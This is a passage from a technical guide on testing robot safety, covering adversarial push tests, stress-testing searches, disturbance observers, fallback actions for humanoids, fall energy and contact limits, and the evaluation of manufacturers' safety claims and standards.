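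Another of their experiments shows why withstanding a repeat of the same attack is limited evidence that a controller has been fixed. They trained the simpler controller with pushes mainly from the front and back, so it was weak against pushes from the side. The first adversary learned to push it to the left. Retraining fixed that weakness, but the controller still could not withstand pushes to the right, which a second adversary learned to exploit. Replaying only the first attack after retraining would have missed this.

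Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. They also did not alter the 208 terrain heights that the contest controller receives, because their method may not work well with so many numbers. The difficulty is far greater for models that turn camera images into movements, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. For these models, searching over a few physical causes, such as the angle of the sun or the position of an object, makes more sense than searching over pixels. Those tests are also easier to repeat on a real robot.

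### Later attacks on walking robots

*Keep on Going* (2025) applies learned attacks to humanoids and adds a limit on the number of attacks. An adversary that disturbs the robot constantly wastes most of its effort on moments when the robot is stable. The paper's adversary learns which moments are critical and what to do in them, and it alters both the readings the controller receives and the commands the controller sends. The limit lets a tester distinguish a robot that falls after two well-timed errors from one that falls only under constant interference.

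*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned safety filter against opponents that were trying to win. In the game, a Unitree Go2 has to reach a line or defend one, and it loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter was trained with MAGICS, the method used in the tugging trials described earlier. In simulated matches between two robots, the robot being tested avoided any safety violation in 90.0% of games. Against a human on a real field, it did so in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The paper's proof assumes a perfect filter, and these failures show how far a learned filter can fall short of that assumption.

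Wu and colleagues also scored each controller by its result against the strongest opponent in the pool. The strongest opponent beat their controller by a net 11% of games and the alternatives by 54% to 75%. This score is more informative than an average when someone may be looking for a weakness, but a stronger opponent could exist outside the pool.

The human trials show why the safety rate from a push test should be reported with measures of the disturbance and of task performance. The person's average peak speed ranged from 0.74 m/s against one controller to 2.40 m/s against another, so the controllers did not face equally hard tests. One controller had a perfect safety record as defender but never stopped the human from scoring.

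### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

Falsification searches for one run that breaks a safety claim. Adaptive stress testing, as So and colleagues describe it, optimises a simulator's random inputs to find likely failures. Both methods require the same four decisions. Suppose the wheeled robot drives at 1.5 m/s and starts full braking 0.475 m from a wall, so that it stops 10 cm short if nobody pushes it.

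1. **The search variable** is whatever the test program may change. Here it is the force on the robot in each tenth of a second until it stops.
2. **The objective** is a score for each run. A falsifier can use the smallest distance to the wall, which it tries to push below zero. Adaptive stress testing also scores how probable the forces are.
3. **The realism limit** excludes disturbances that could not occur, for example by capping the force at 60 N.
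4. **The stopping rule** fixes in advance how many runs the program may use, how often it restarts from a new point, and whether it continues after the first failure.

The falsifier simulates a run, scores it, changes the forces and tries again, keeping changes that improve the score. With forces capped at 60 N, it settles on a constant 60 N push, and the robot hits the wall at 0.59 m/s.

For adaptive stress testing, suppose that the force in each tenth of a second is independent of the others and follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 20 N. The log-probability of a sequence is then, apart from a constant,

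−(F₁² + F₂² + … + Fₙ²)/(2·20²)

so the likeliest crash is the one with the smallest sum of squared forces. It starts with a push of about 58 N that fades to nothing over 0.6 seconds. A steady push of 38 N also just reaches the wall, but it is about 20 times less likely. As with a blow, force does more damage early in the stop.

Under the same distribution, random pushes would cause a crash about once in 40,000 stops. A tester who simulated 1,000 random stops would have about a 2% chance of finding a crash.

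Whether a search succeeds can depend on its objective. Falls are rare at first, so Shi and colleagues also rewarded their adversary for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints. When they rewarded it only for lowering the walking controller's own training score, the adversary learned to disrupt the robot's walking but failed to make it fall, because that score mostly measures how well the robot follows speed commands.

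The limits that keep attacks realistic need as much care. The first attacks in the Zurich study flipped between extremes, whereas the measured orientation errors drifted, so the researchers penalised abrupt changes. The same penalty would be wrong for a robot in a crowd, because it would exclude a sudden knock.

### Why an empty search proves little

A search that finds no failure may have stopped too early or got stuck near a harmless disturbance. Its objective may have misdirected it, as in the spoiled walking. The search variables may not have included the dangerous input, or the simulator may lack the physics that causes the failure. Ten thousand search runs without a crash do not give a failure rate. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to them, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones and the runs are not a sample of normal operation.

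A search that finds no failures is more informative if it has been restarted several times, because Shi and colleagues found that each training run tended to settle on a single attack. By changing the weights in the objective, they also found cases in which the robot's body hit its own leg or a knee motor exceeded its torque limit.

A tester can also measure how good the search is by planting a fault, such as weaker braking in one narrow situation, without telling the people who run the search. Finding it shows that they can find faults of that kind, but if they miss it, their failure to find other faults is little evidence that none exist.

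For a robot as simple as the wheeled one, the stopping-distance formula is enough to check whether the bound holds, so no search is needed. Falsification is meant for robots whose motion is too complicated to calculate this way, and its value is in the failures it finds.

### A physical test ladder

Hardware tests should begin with conditions in which a failure does little damage. The test sequence below uses the delivery robot's bounds of 60 N and 0.1 seconds of delay. For a legged robot, the testers would test walking and standing instead of braking.

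| Stage | Test | Before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Search for the worst disturbances inside the bound; save failures and near misses | No unexplained failure inside the bound |
| Robot on a tether | Normal driving, emergency stop and fallback action, without pushes | Measured motion agrees with the simulation |
| 50% of the bound | 30 N pushes from every side and height | No failure |
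| 100% | 60 N pushes, including the worst cases from the simulation | No failure in the number of trials fixed beforehand |
| 150% | 90 N pushes | Harm stays within the limit the maker has stated |
| Sensors | Tape or cloth over the camera; delays of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 s | Robot stays safe inside the bounds and detects when it is outside them |
| Combinations | Pushes together with sensor faults and slippery floors | Same conditions as for the separate tests |

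The tether has to stay slack, or it will hold the robot up. A load sensor in the line shows when the tether carries weight, and the testers should count those trials as failures. They also need to define a fall by something other than the robot reaching the floor, such as a maximum tilt of the body.

Testers can inject delays precisely in software, as the Zurich team did with orientation errors on the real robot. Covering a lens with tape is less repeatable, but it also tests whether the robot detects the obstruction.

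Three force levels, eight directions, two heights, four sensor conditions and three floors make 576 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 96 hours at one push a minute. A well-chosen set of 32 tests can include every pair of settings at least once. Covering every pair is a sensible minimum, because any two kinds of attack together defeated the contest controller. But these tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, so the plan should also include the worst combinations from the simulated search.

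### Measuring the push

Hands, feet and swinging balls do not push a robot with the same force each time, so Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, used a machine from car-safety research. Compressed air drives its 6.4 kg ram in a straight line, at a speed within 0.1 m/s of the setting. They hit the Digit humanoid from the front 36 times, about 1 m above the ground, while it walked on the spot under one of three controllers. Foam protected the robot, and a loose connection to an overhead rail caught it if it fell.

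The researchers argue for recording the ram's momentum instead of its force. Force depends on how long the contact lasts, which varies with how the robot moves, so two controllers can receive the same blow and produce different force readings. The best controller withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, close to the average reported for an Olympic boxer's straight punch. But the ram sometimes bounced back, and the robot then received more momentum than the ram carried before impact. A complete record must therefore also include the ram's speed after contact.

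Harder blows did not always have worse results. With one controller, the robot fell after an impact at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s. With another, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. The blows landed at different moments in the stride, and the robot's response depends on its exact posture. A robot that passes at 100% of the bound therefore still needs the 50% tests, and a single "maximum survivable push" implies false precision.

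The test equipment has to match the kind of bound. A slow pusher with a force sensor suits the delivery robot's 60 N bound, while the ram suits a bound on blows. A 60 N push lasting one second delivers 60 N·s. To deliver that much in one blow, the ram would have to hit the robot at 9.4 m/s. If the contact lasted 0.05 seconds, the average force would be 1,200 N, which is 20 times the robot's peak limit, so the blow would not test the same bound.

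Weng and colleagues raised the air pressure step by step and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. This stopping rule protects an expensive robot but leaves the least data on the weakest controller, which received nine impacts while the others received 13 and 14. Testers who use such a rule should publish the result of every trial, not just the percentage survived.

For each trial, the log should contain:

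- the force or momentum over time, with its direction and point of contact
- the robot's posture, speed and phase of stride at contact
- the floor, load, battery charge, motor temperatures and software version
- the commands before and after the safety layer, the value of h and any slack
- the outcome, the recovery time or speed of impact, and any load on the tether

Abandoned trials belong in the log too, with the reason.

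The measurements from a test are often more informative than its outcome. Based on the delivery robot's record, it should travel about 0.80 m before stopping when a 60 N push and a 0.1 s delay occur together. If it travels 0.95 m in an open hall, it hits nothing, but at least one number in the record is wrong.

### Checking the simulation against the hardware

A search in simulation can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Developers usually vary settings such as mass and friction at random, hoping the range covers reality. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that this can produce only errors that the simulator's equations allow. Many simulators do not let developers change the softness of contacts during training. Simplified motor models also omit friction that changes with speed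 and the uneven pull of a motor's magnets.

One training method adds an error to each joint's torque in simulation. A small neural network calculates the error from the robot's state, and the network gets new random weights at the start of each trial. TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid, coped better with unfamiliar conditions after this training than after ordinary randomisation. Testers could also vary this kind of error when searching for failures, although a random network does not show which errors the real joints make.

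Before a hardware trial, the testers run the simulation with the trial's starting posture and disturbance and record the prediction. Afterwards they check whether the robot's joint angles, body tilt, step timing and outcome match the prediction within tolerances they set beforehand. The simulation should model a ram as a moving mass that hits the robot. Weng and colleagues criticise simulated pushes whose direction stays fixed while the body turns away.

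Checking only whether a simulation predicts the right outcome is a weak test. The Zurich team also compared joint movements, and their simulation correctly predicted a fall at 3° and none at 2°. But they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately on the real robot, so the check did not cover the force attacks. A simulation that correctly predicts all 20 independent trials could still be wrong in up to 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. The comparison should include trials near the boundary between recovery and falling, because even a poor simulator can correctly predict that a robot will survive a gentle push.

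If the robot falls where the simulation predicted a recovery, the testers have to correct the simulator and repeat the search, because the earlier searches that found no failures used an inaccurate model.

### Standard test methods for legged robots

A standard would let buyers compare push tests from different makers. In July 2023, ASTM (2023), an international standards organisation, announced a proposed test of how well legged robots resist disturbances. It quoted Bowen Weng, the lead researcher of the ram study, who wanted measurements of whether a robot can walk without falling. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives the lack of any standard in the area as the reason for the project. The entry lists no ballot, and ASTM has not yet published the test.

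In April 2026, the US standards institute NIST proposed a set of basic tasks for humanoids, called the *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. The tasks cover walking, handling objects and working in confined spaces, but the written outline does not mention pushes. NIST plans to publish combined results under agreements that can keep the makers' names confidential, so the results would show the state of the industry but would not help buyers choose between robots.

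The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first international standard for testing the movement of legged robots around the start of September 2026. It covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to 李's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026). Qiao Bo, who convenes ISO's study group on legged robots, told 经济日报 in *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026) that companies had each tested in their own way, so their data did not match. The newspaper itself lists resistance to impacts among the situations that make a robot's performance hard to assess. Neither report describes a push test in the standard. A Chinese certification scheme and the World Humanoid Robot Games already use the standard's measures.

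China has also published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that one of them specifies a common simulation platform, so that different companies can run the same scenes under the same rules. Others set a minimum of 200 updates a second for the robot's estimate of its own joints and posture, and a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. Testers can use these figures to set delays and speeds, but not to decide how hard a push the robot must withstand. Work has begun on a separate series of national test methods for humanoids, according to 证券时报's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动*.

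## Detecting a broken assumption and limiting the harm

A delivery robot can pass every test with 60 N pushes and then receive a 90 N shove on its first day in service. The shove breaks an assumption of its safety proof, so the proof no longer applies, but its safety filter keeps approving commands as before. To limit the harm, the robot has to detect the broken assumption in time and still be able to perform a suitable fallback action. If it can't do both, the only protection left is physical, such as low weight, low speed, padding and distance.

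### Inferring a force from unexplained motion

A disturbance observer is software that calculates an outside force from motion that the robot's commands do not explain. It needs no force sensor. Comparing measured acceleration with commanded acceleration is the obvious method, but acceleration readings are noisy, so many observers use momentum instead. For the 60 kg wheeled robot, the calculation is

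estimated push = K × (measured momentum − predicted momentum)

The software updates the predicted momentum continuously from the commanded force and the push it has estimated so far. If the robot gains momentum that these two don't explain, the estimate rises. When a steady push F has lasted for a time t, the estimate is

F·(1 − e^(−K·t))

The gain K determines how fast the estimate reacts. With K at 3 per second, the estimate reaches 95% of the push after one second. With K at 20, this takes 0.15 seconds, but the estimate is noisier. A 0.02 m/s error in the speed reading looks like a push of 3.6 N at the lower gain and 24 N at the higher one.

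Without noise, the estimate is a weighted average of past forces, so it can't exceed 60 N unless the push has. An estimate above 60 N therefore means that the robot's disturbance bound has failed, but the bound may also have failed while the estimate is still below 60 N. With K at 3, the estimate takes 0.37 seconds to pass 60 N under a steady 90 N push, and 1.4 seconds under a steady 61 N push.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, build an observer into a safety filter and prove a limit on its error:

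error ≤ D·e^(−K·t) + (R/K)·(1 − e^(−K·t))

D is the largest possible disturbance and R is the fastest rate at which it can change. If pushes on the wheeled robot never exceed 60 N or change by more than 30 N per second, an observer with K = 3 estimates the push to within 12.5 N after one second. The filter can then allow for the estimated push plus or minus 12.5 N, instead of always allowing for a push of 60 N.

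In a simulation, a filter that ignored the disturbance let a moving mass cross a forbidden line. A worst-case filter and the observer-based filter both prevented this, and the observer-based one allowed higher speeds.

The limit on R rules out many real shoves. A push that rises from zero to 60 N in 0.05 seconds changes at 1,200 N per second. With K at 3, the error limit then grows towards 400 N, which is too large to be useful. The proof also assumes that the robot's state is known exactly.

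### ADAPT on a humanoid

*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a momentum observer on a Unitree G1 humanoid to estimate unexplained forces and torques in 35 channels, one for each of the 29 joints and six for the body's movement and rotation. The learned walking controller receives these estimates as an extra input.

Lyu and colleagues tested the observer alone by adding known torques at four joints while the robot walked at 0.8 m/s. In simulation, the estimates followed the torques closely. On the real robot, the estimates showed when each torque began and its relative size, but with larger errors. The researchers attribute these errors to effects such as joint friction and inaccurate motor models, which the observer cannot distinguish from a push. A monitor does not always need to make that distinction, because a disturbance bound covers everything the model leaves out.

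The estimates improved the robot's walking. The ADAPT controller, which uses them, had trained with forces of up to 40 N on the torso. In simulation at 60 N, it followed the commanded speed better and drifted less than a controller without the estimates. In a test on the real robot, a 4 kg weight in one hand, heavier than any load in training, pulled the robot towards the loaded side when it used the ordinary controller. With the ADAPT controller, the robot leaned the other way and walked straighter.

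This observer would be too slow to warn of a sudden shove. Its gain is 3 per second, and a further filter smooths out changes faster than about one cycle per second. The estimate of a steady push therefore reaches only about 20% of its true size after 0.3 seconds and half after 0.5 seconds. For a 500 N blow that lasts a tenth of a second, the estimate never exceeds about 75 N. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay for sudden pushes and foot impacts. They did not test the estimates as an alarm. Such an alarm would be better at detecting an overloaded hand or a sustained pull than a blow.

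### Disagreeing sensors and missing commands

Two sensors that measure the same distance can be checked against each other, with an alarm if they differ by more than their normal errors allow. If a laser and a camera can each be wrong by 10 cm, they may differ by 20 cm when both are working properly. With the alarm set at 20 cm, one sensor can be wrong by 30 cm without triggering it if the other is wrong by 10 cm in the same direction. A filter that uses either reading therefore needs a 30 cm margin. The comparison also fails if fog affects both sensors equally.

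A safety filter also detects a problem when it finds no permitted command, though often late. If a person steps out 0.3 m ahead of the wheeled robot while it is moving at its full speed of 1.5 m/s, full braking can only slow it to 0.67 m/s before impact.

In the design by van Wijk and colleagues, the robot switches to its backup action whenever the filter finds no command, and continues until the filter finds one. The proof covers this switch because the backup action is safe for every disturbance within the bound. If a stronger push left the filter without a command, the backup action may still help, but its safety is not guaranteed.

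### Halting when even the fallback is uncertain

Some robots use a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the effects of the robot's actions from camera images. Such a model can be confidently wrong about situations its training data do not cover. In one simulation, a car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the data, and the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe.

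Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address this with a filter called UNISafe. It adds a group of smaller networks that all predict the result of the same action. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones. During training, the filter treats strong disagreement as a failure and learns a fallback action that avoids it. A version with a halt rule works as follows:

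1. If the task controller's command leads to a safe and familiar state, the robot carries it out.
2. If not, the robot takes the fallback action, provided that the networks agree about its result.
3. If they disagree about the fallback action too, the robot halts and a person has to step in.

The researchers set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, using recorded runs excluded from training. With 95% probability, at least 95% of the steps in a new run of the same kind should stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not limit how many alarms are missed when conditions are unfamiliar.

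In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off. The results are from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

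UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. It also overrode the task controller about 38% of the time. The version in the last row failed slightly less often but left far more runs unfinished.

The researchers replayed 50 recorded attempts at the block game Jenga on a real robot arm. The tower had collapsed in all of the original attempts. Fewer replays ended in collapse with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. The researchers also demonstrated the halt rule in a few example scenes. The arm kept working when the target block had a new colour and halted when the image differed greatly from the training data. They did not report rates of missed or needless halts.

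Seo and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee safety and that they assume no unknown disturbances during operation. Halting is easier for an arm fixed to a table than for a humanoid, whose legs must keep working to hold it up.

### Detection before the fall

A monitor can prevent a failure only if

detection time + response time < time to failure

Suppose the wheeled robot is driving at 1.5 m/s with a filter that allows for 60 N. When it is 1 m from a wall, a steady 90 N push towards the wall begins. The brakes can now slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.75 m to stop. An observer with K = 20 raises the alarm after 0.055 seconds, and the brakes respond 0.1 seconds later. By then the robot has travelled 0.23 m, and it stops about 2 cm from the wall.

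With K at 3, the alarm takes 0.37 seconds to go off. By then, the ordinary filter has already started full braking 0.56 m from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at 0.75 m/s.

A humanoid has less time. The table is for the 80 kg robot, with its mass at a height of 0.9 m, after a 50 N·s blow from behind. It assumes that a step takes 0.35 seconds and reaches at most 50 cm beyond the robot's old toe position.

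| Time after the blow | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.17 s | Last chance to start a recovery step |
| 0.4 s | The estimate from an observer with ADAPT's settings peaks |
| 0.52 s | Last chance for the foot to land, before the capture point is out of reach |
| About 1 s | A robot that has not stepped reaches the ground |

The recovery step must therefore use faster signals, such as those from a gyroscope, which measures the body's rotation directly. Even if nothing hits it, a stiff-legged robot leaning 5 degrees past its balance point reaches the ground in about 1.1 seconds.

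### False alarms

A more sensitive monitor warns earlier but also raises more false alarms. In another test, Seo and colleagues simulated a car with a forbidden area that was missing from its training data. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. With a lower threshold, it correctly classified 96% of the unsafe states and 85% of the safe ones. With a higher threshold, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states but 98% of the safe ones.

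A monitor that checks 50 times a second makes 1.8 million checks in a ten-hour day. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will raise about 1,800 false alarms a day. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about one every year and a half and delay detection by only 0.04 seconds. That false alarm rate assumes the errors are independent, which real sensor errors often aren't.

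A false alarm usually delays a wheeled robot by a few seconds, but a humanoid can fall while carrying out the fallback action. Suppose a humanoid kneels whenever its monitor raises an alarm, and falls in 1 of 2,000 attempts. If the monitor prevents 0.9 falls per 1,000 hours and gives one false alarm an hour, the false alarms cause 0.5 falls in the same period, more than half as many as the monitor prevents. At ten false alarms an hour, they cause five falls in that period, and the robot would be safer without the monitor.

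Designers can reduce this drawback by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A robot might slow down after one suspicious reading and stop or kneel only if such readings continue. Slowing down disrupts the robot's work only slightly, and halving the wheeled robot's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A wheeled robot on level ground can brake, switch off its motors and stay where it is, but a standing humanoid falls if its motors lose power. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid falling this way can crush someone.

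Agility Robotics, the American maker of the Digit humanoid, therefore keeps the motors powered after an emergency stop is triggered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This is a category 1 stop, the second kind in IEC 60204-1. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that Digit has a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d, a reliability grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That grade does not cover the robot's ability to stay upright.

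A controlled stop also requires charged batteries, working leg motors and correct balance software. Feng and colleagues advise against emergency stops that depend solely on ordinary control software, but this advice is hard to follow on a humanoid because a separate switch that cuts the power would make the robot fall.

| Fallback action | What has to work | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Braking on wheels | Brakes and grip | The robot may block the way or tip over |
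| Standing still on two legs | Power, leg motors, balance software | Another push or a power failure |
| Kneeling or sitting | The same, until the robot is down | Its limbs may trap someone as it goes down |
| Controlled collapse | Fault detection, and some working joints or dampers | The robot may land on someone beside it |
| Handing over to a person | A stable robot and a working connection | The person may act too late |

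Kneeling suits a robot that is still balanced. Lowering its mass by 45 cm takes at least 0.3 seconds, the time of a free fall, and about 0.6 seconds if the robot accelerates downwards at half the rate of free fall and then slows at the same rate. Either is too slow for a robot that has 0.17 seconds to start a recovery step, but fast enough if a person is still several metres away. Kneeling also makes a later fall less dangerous, because the robot has less far to drop.

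A controlled collapse is a last resort. A robot that folds straight down releases about as much energy as one that topples, but over a smaller area. If its legs push back with a force equal to half its weight on the way down, they absorb half the energy. The legs need working motors or mechanical dampers to do this.

Handing over control to a person takes too long to prevent a fall. Remote staff connected to the Cruise taxi within five seconds, but that was too late to stop it from pulling over. A person can decide what happens next only once the robot is stable. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld device that lets a manager stop a robot. The partners also plan to use sensors elsewhere in the building. These could help more than the handheld device, because a sensor that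 detects a person 3 m before the robot does gives the robot almost two more seconds to react at walking pace.

### What Agility and Neura say their humanoids do

Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work close to people without barriers. According to the company's press release, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, the robot monitors for people and avoids them, stops or sits down in response. A separate safety controller triggers the response, and lights and sounds warn people before the robot moves. The company expects to give its first customers access in the first half of 2027.

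*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can kneel, but not how often it detects people in time or how often it falls while kneeling. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says it has solved the problem of working safely near people, and describes a robot that recognises a human and powers off parts of itself. Switching off the arms would make contact with them less dangerous, but switching off the legs of a standing robot would make it fall.

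Agility Robotics also says that Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent field evaluation against US workplace safety standards on a customer's production line. That evaluation came before Digit 5, so it is not evidence that the new robot's detection and kneeling work. The 65,000 hours of operation that the company cites come from Digit 4. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safe the robot is near people. The article also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than wheeled robots.

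The German company Neura Robotics describes a different last resort for its 4NE1, a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kg. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a fault occurs, such as a knee that stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. The article gives no test results. A useful test would disable each joint in turn at different moments in the stride and record how far from its feet the robot lands.

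### Protection that needs no correct software

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass × gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) × the height that its centre of mass drops, whatever the software does.

| Robot | Drop of the centre of mass | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 129 kg, the weight of Digit 5 | 0.8 m | 1,010 J |
| 80 kg | 0.8 m | 630 J |
| 80 kg, already kneeling | 0.35 m | 275 J |
| 30 kg | 0.8 m | 235 J |
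| 15 kg, four-legged | 0.3 m | 44 J |

By comparison, the 60 kg wheeled robot has 68 J of kinetic energy at its top speed of 1.5 m/s and 7.5 J at 0.5 m/s. A toppling 80 kg robot therefore releases about nine times as much energy as the wheeled robot has at full speed. The toppling robot's head can reach the ground at 7 to 8 m/s. Making a robot lighter reduces the energy of its fall in proportion, and making it shorter reduces the drop.

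Some manufacturers avoid legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, and one of its founders told the Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall". A low centre of mass makes a robot harder to tip. A robot with a base 0.6 m wide tips over on an 18-degree slope if its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, and on a 45-degree slope if the height is 0.3 m. But a heavy load in a raised arm raises the centre of mass, and a hard enough push can tip any free-standing robot.

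Designers can also limit the force of a robot's arms with small motors or with clutches that slip under load. Legs and brakes are harder to weaken, because the robot may need their full strength to keep its balance or stop in time.

### Contact limits and why they exclude falls

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 also covers industrial robots that may touch people. It adopted contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, which gives a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 N if the robot clamps a person against something and 280 N for a brief impact. The limits for the face are much lower, and they permit no brief impacts to the face or skull.

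Pressure needs a separate limit from force because a given force produces more pressure on a smaller contact area. A force of 140 N on a flat surface of 10 cm² produces 14 N/cm². The same force on a corner of 1 cm² produces 140 N/cm², which exceeds the clamping limit of 120 N/cm² for the breastbone.

ISO/TS 15066 treats the chest as a spring that needs 25 N for each millimetre of compression. At the 280 N limit, it compresses by 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 J. If the person's upper body has an effective mass of 40 kg, the 60 kg wheeled robot reaches this limit at 0.36 m/s. Soft padding that compresses by 56 mm under the same force raises the permitted speed to 0.89 m/s. The delivery robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s would still be too high for contact with a chest.

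A falling humanoid is far outside these limits. The 630 J from an 80 kg robot is about 400 times what the chest absorbs at the limit for a brief impact, though only part of that energy would go into the person. Even without an impact, the robot's weight of 785 N is more than five times the clamping limit for the chest. If half of that weight rests on a person lying on the floor, the force is still almost three times the limit. A 30 kg robot weighs 294 N and would also exceed the limit if its full weight rested on the chest.

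The limits are meant for contact that designers can control by restricting the robot's speed and motor force. Neither restriction has much effect once the robot is falling, because gravity supplies the force. A manufacturer can therefore show that a humanoid's arms meet the contact limits without showing that the robot is safe to stand beside. An ISO panel is working on a standard that addresses the dangers of robots losing their balance, and expects to publish it by mid-2028.

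Until a manufacturer can show that falls near people are rare enough, distance is the most dependable protection. A humanoid 1.8 m tall can hit anything within about 1.8 m of its feet, or farther if it stumbles first or is holding its arms up. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m during a one-second fall, so the clear space has to extend at least 3.4 m. A fence can stand closer if it is strong enough to stop the falling robot.

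Fences take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told a reporter in an article carried by Claims Journal that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 m². The lost space gives manufacturers a strong commercial reason to replace fences with software.

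## Judging a safety claim against standards, law and the limits of proof

A warehouse that takes down its fences depends on the maker's claim that software can replace them. Such claims often come as short phrases like "provably safe" or "certified". An assessor can find out what a phrase covers by asking five questions in this order:

1. What does the proof or certificate establish? "Never touches a person" and "fails less than once in a million hours" are different results.
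2. Which model does it describe? A proof about a 60 kg mass on dry paving applies to a real robot only as far as the two behave alike.
3. What are the bounds? Each one needs a number, a unit and a duration.
4. What evidence supports each bound, and who collected it?
5. Who answers for events outside the bounds, and what does the robot do when they happen?

The order saves work, because evidence can't support a claim until someone has said what the claim is.

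### A research claim

Alan and colleagues, who built the safety filter for the full-size truck, write that their controller "achieves safety without conceding performance", but their theorem only limits how far the truck can fall short of its required following distance. The theorem assumes that the filter can command any acceleration and that the error is at most 4.5 m/s², a bound based on the largest error they measured.

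The claim fits some of the tested settings better than others. With the moderate varying setting, the truck kept its required distance in all three runs while following about 19% farther back than usual, but the theorem would still allow a shortfall of 4.4 m. "Achieves safety" therefore describes only those three runs, which all used the same recording of a braking vehicle. Even if they were independent and typical, three runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 63%.

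A more exact claim would be that the truck falls at most 4.4 m short for errors up to 4.5 m/s², provided its brakes can deliver what the filter commands. A haulage company that installed the filter would have to answer the fifth question, which a research paper can leave open.

### A manufacturer's claim

Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that its MR-1 was the first fast industrial arm to receive safety certification for work without a fence. Its chief executive said that the company's proximity sensing suits robots "in any form" and lets them "autonomously and safely adjust to the world around them".

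The certificate, issued by the Finnish testing company SGS Fimko, covers much less than that. It applies to one model of arm with a reach of 0.9 m and a payload of 5 kg. The arm's safety functions meet performance level d, the same reliability grade as Digit's safety controller. That grade does not measure how many people the sensors detect, or from how far away.

One of the two standards on the certificate, ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots. Its 2025 edition excludes the hazards of arms on mobile platforms and of places open to the public, so a certificate to it cannot support a claim about humanoids or household robots. The press release also describes the arm as safe "out of the box", but the standard treats a robot as an incomplete machine. According to ISO, only a complete application can be validated for work alongside people, because the tool, the load and the layout all affect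 the danger.

The release gives a top speed of up to 10 m/s but no detection range, reaction time or assumed walking speed, so a buyer cannot use it to calculate a safe separation distance. At top speed, the tip of the arm travels 1 m in a tenth of a second, more than the arm's reach. According to the release, the robot has 47 safety functions, against 17 in the most common robots, but a buyer cannot tell from the count which hazards they cover. The buyer should ask for the missing numbers and for the name of the company that will validate the finished installation.

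### The draft standard for balancing robots

No international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the proposal for one, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 omits the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

The draft standard ISO/CD 25785-1 should fill the gap. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* entry listed it at stage 30.20, when committee members comment on a draft. A wider vote and final approval come later. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). That would be 36 months after the project's approval, a pace she considers fast for a standard.

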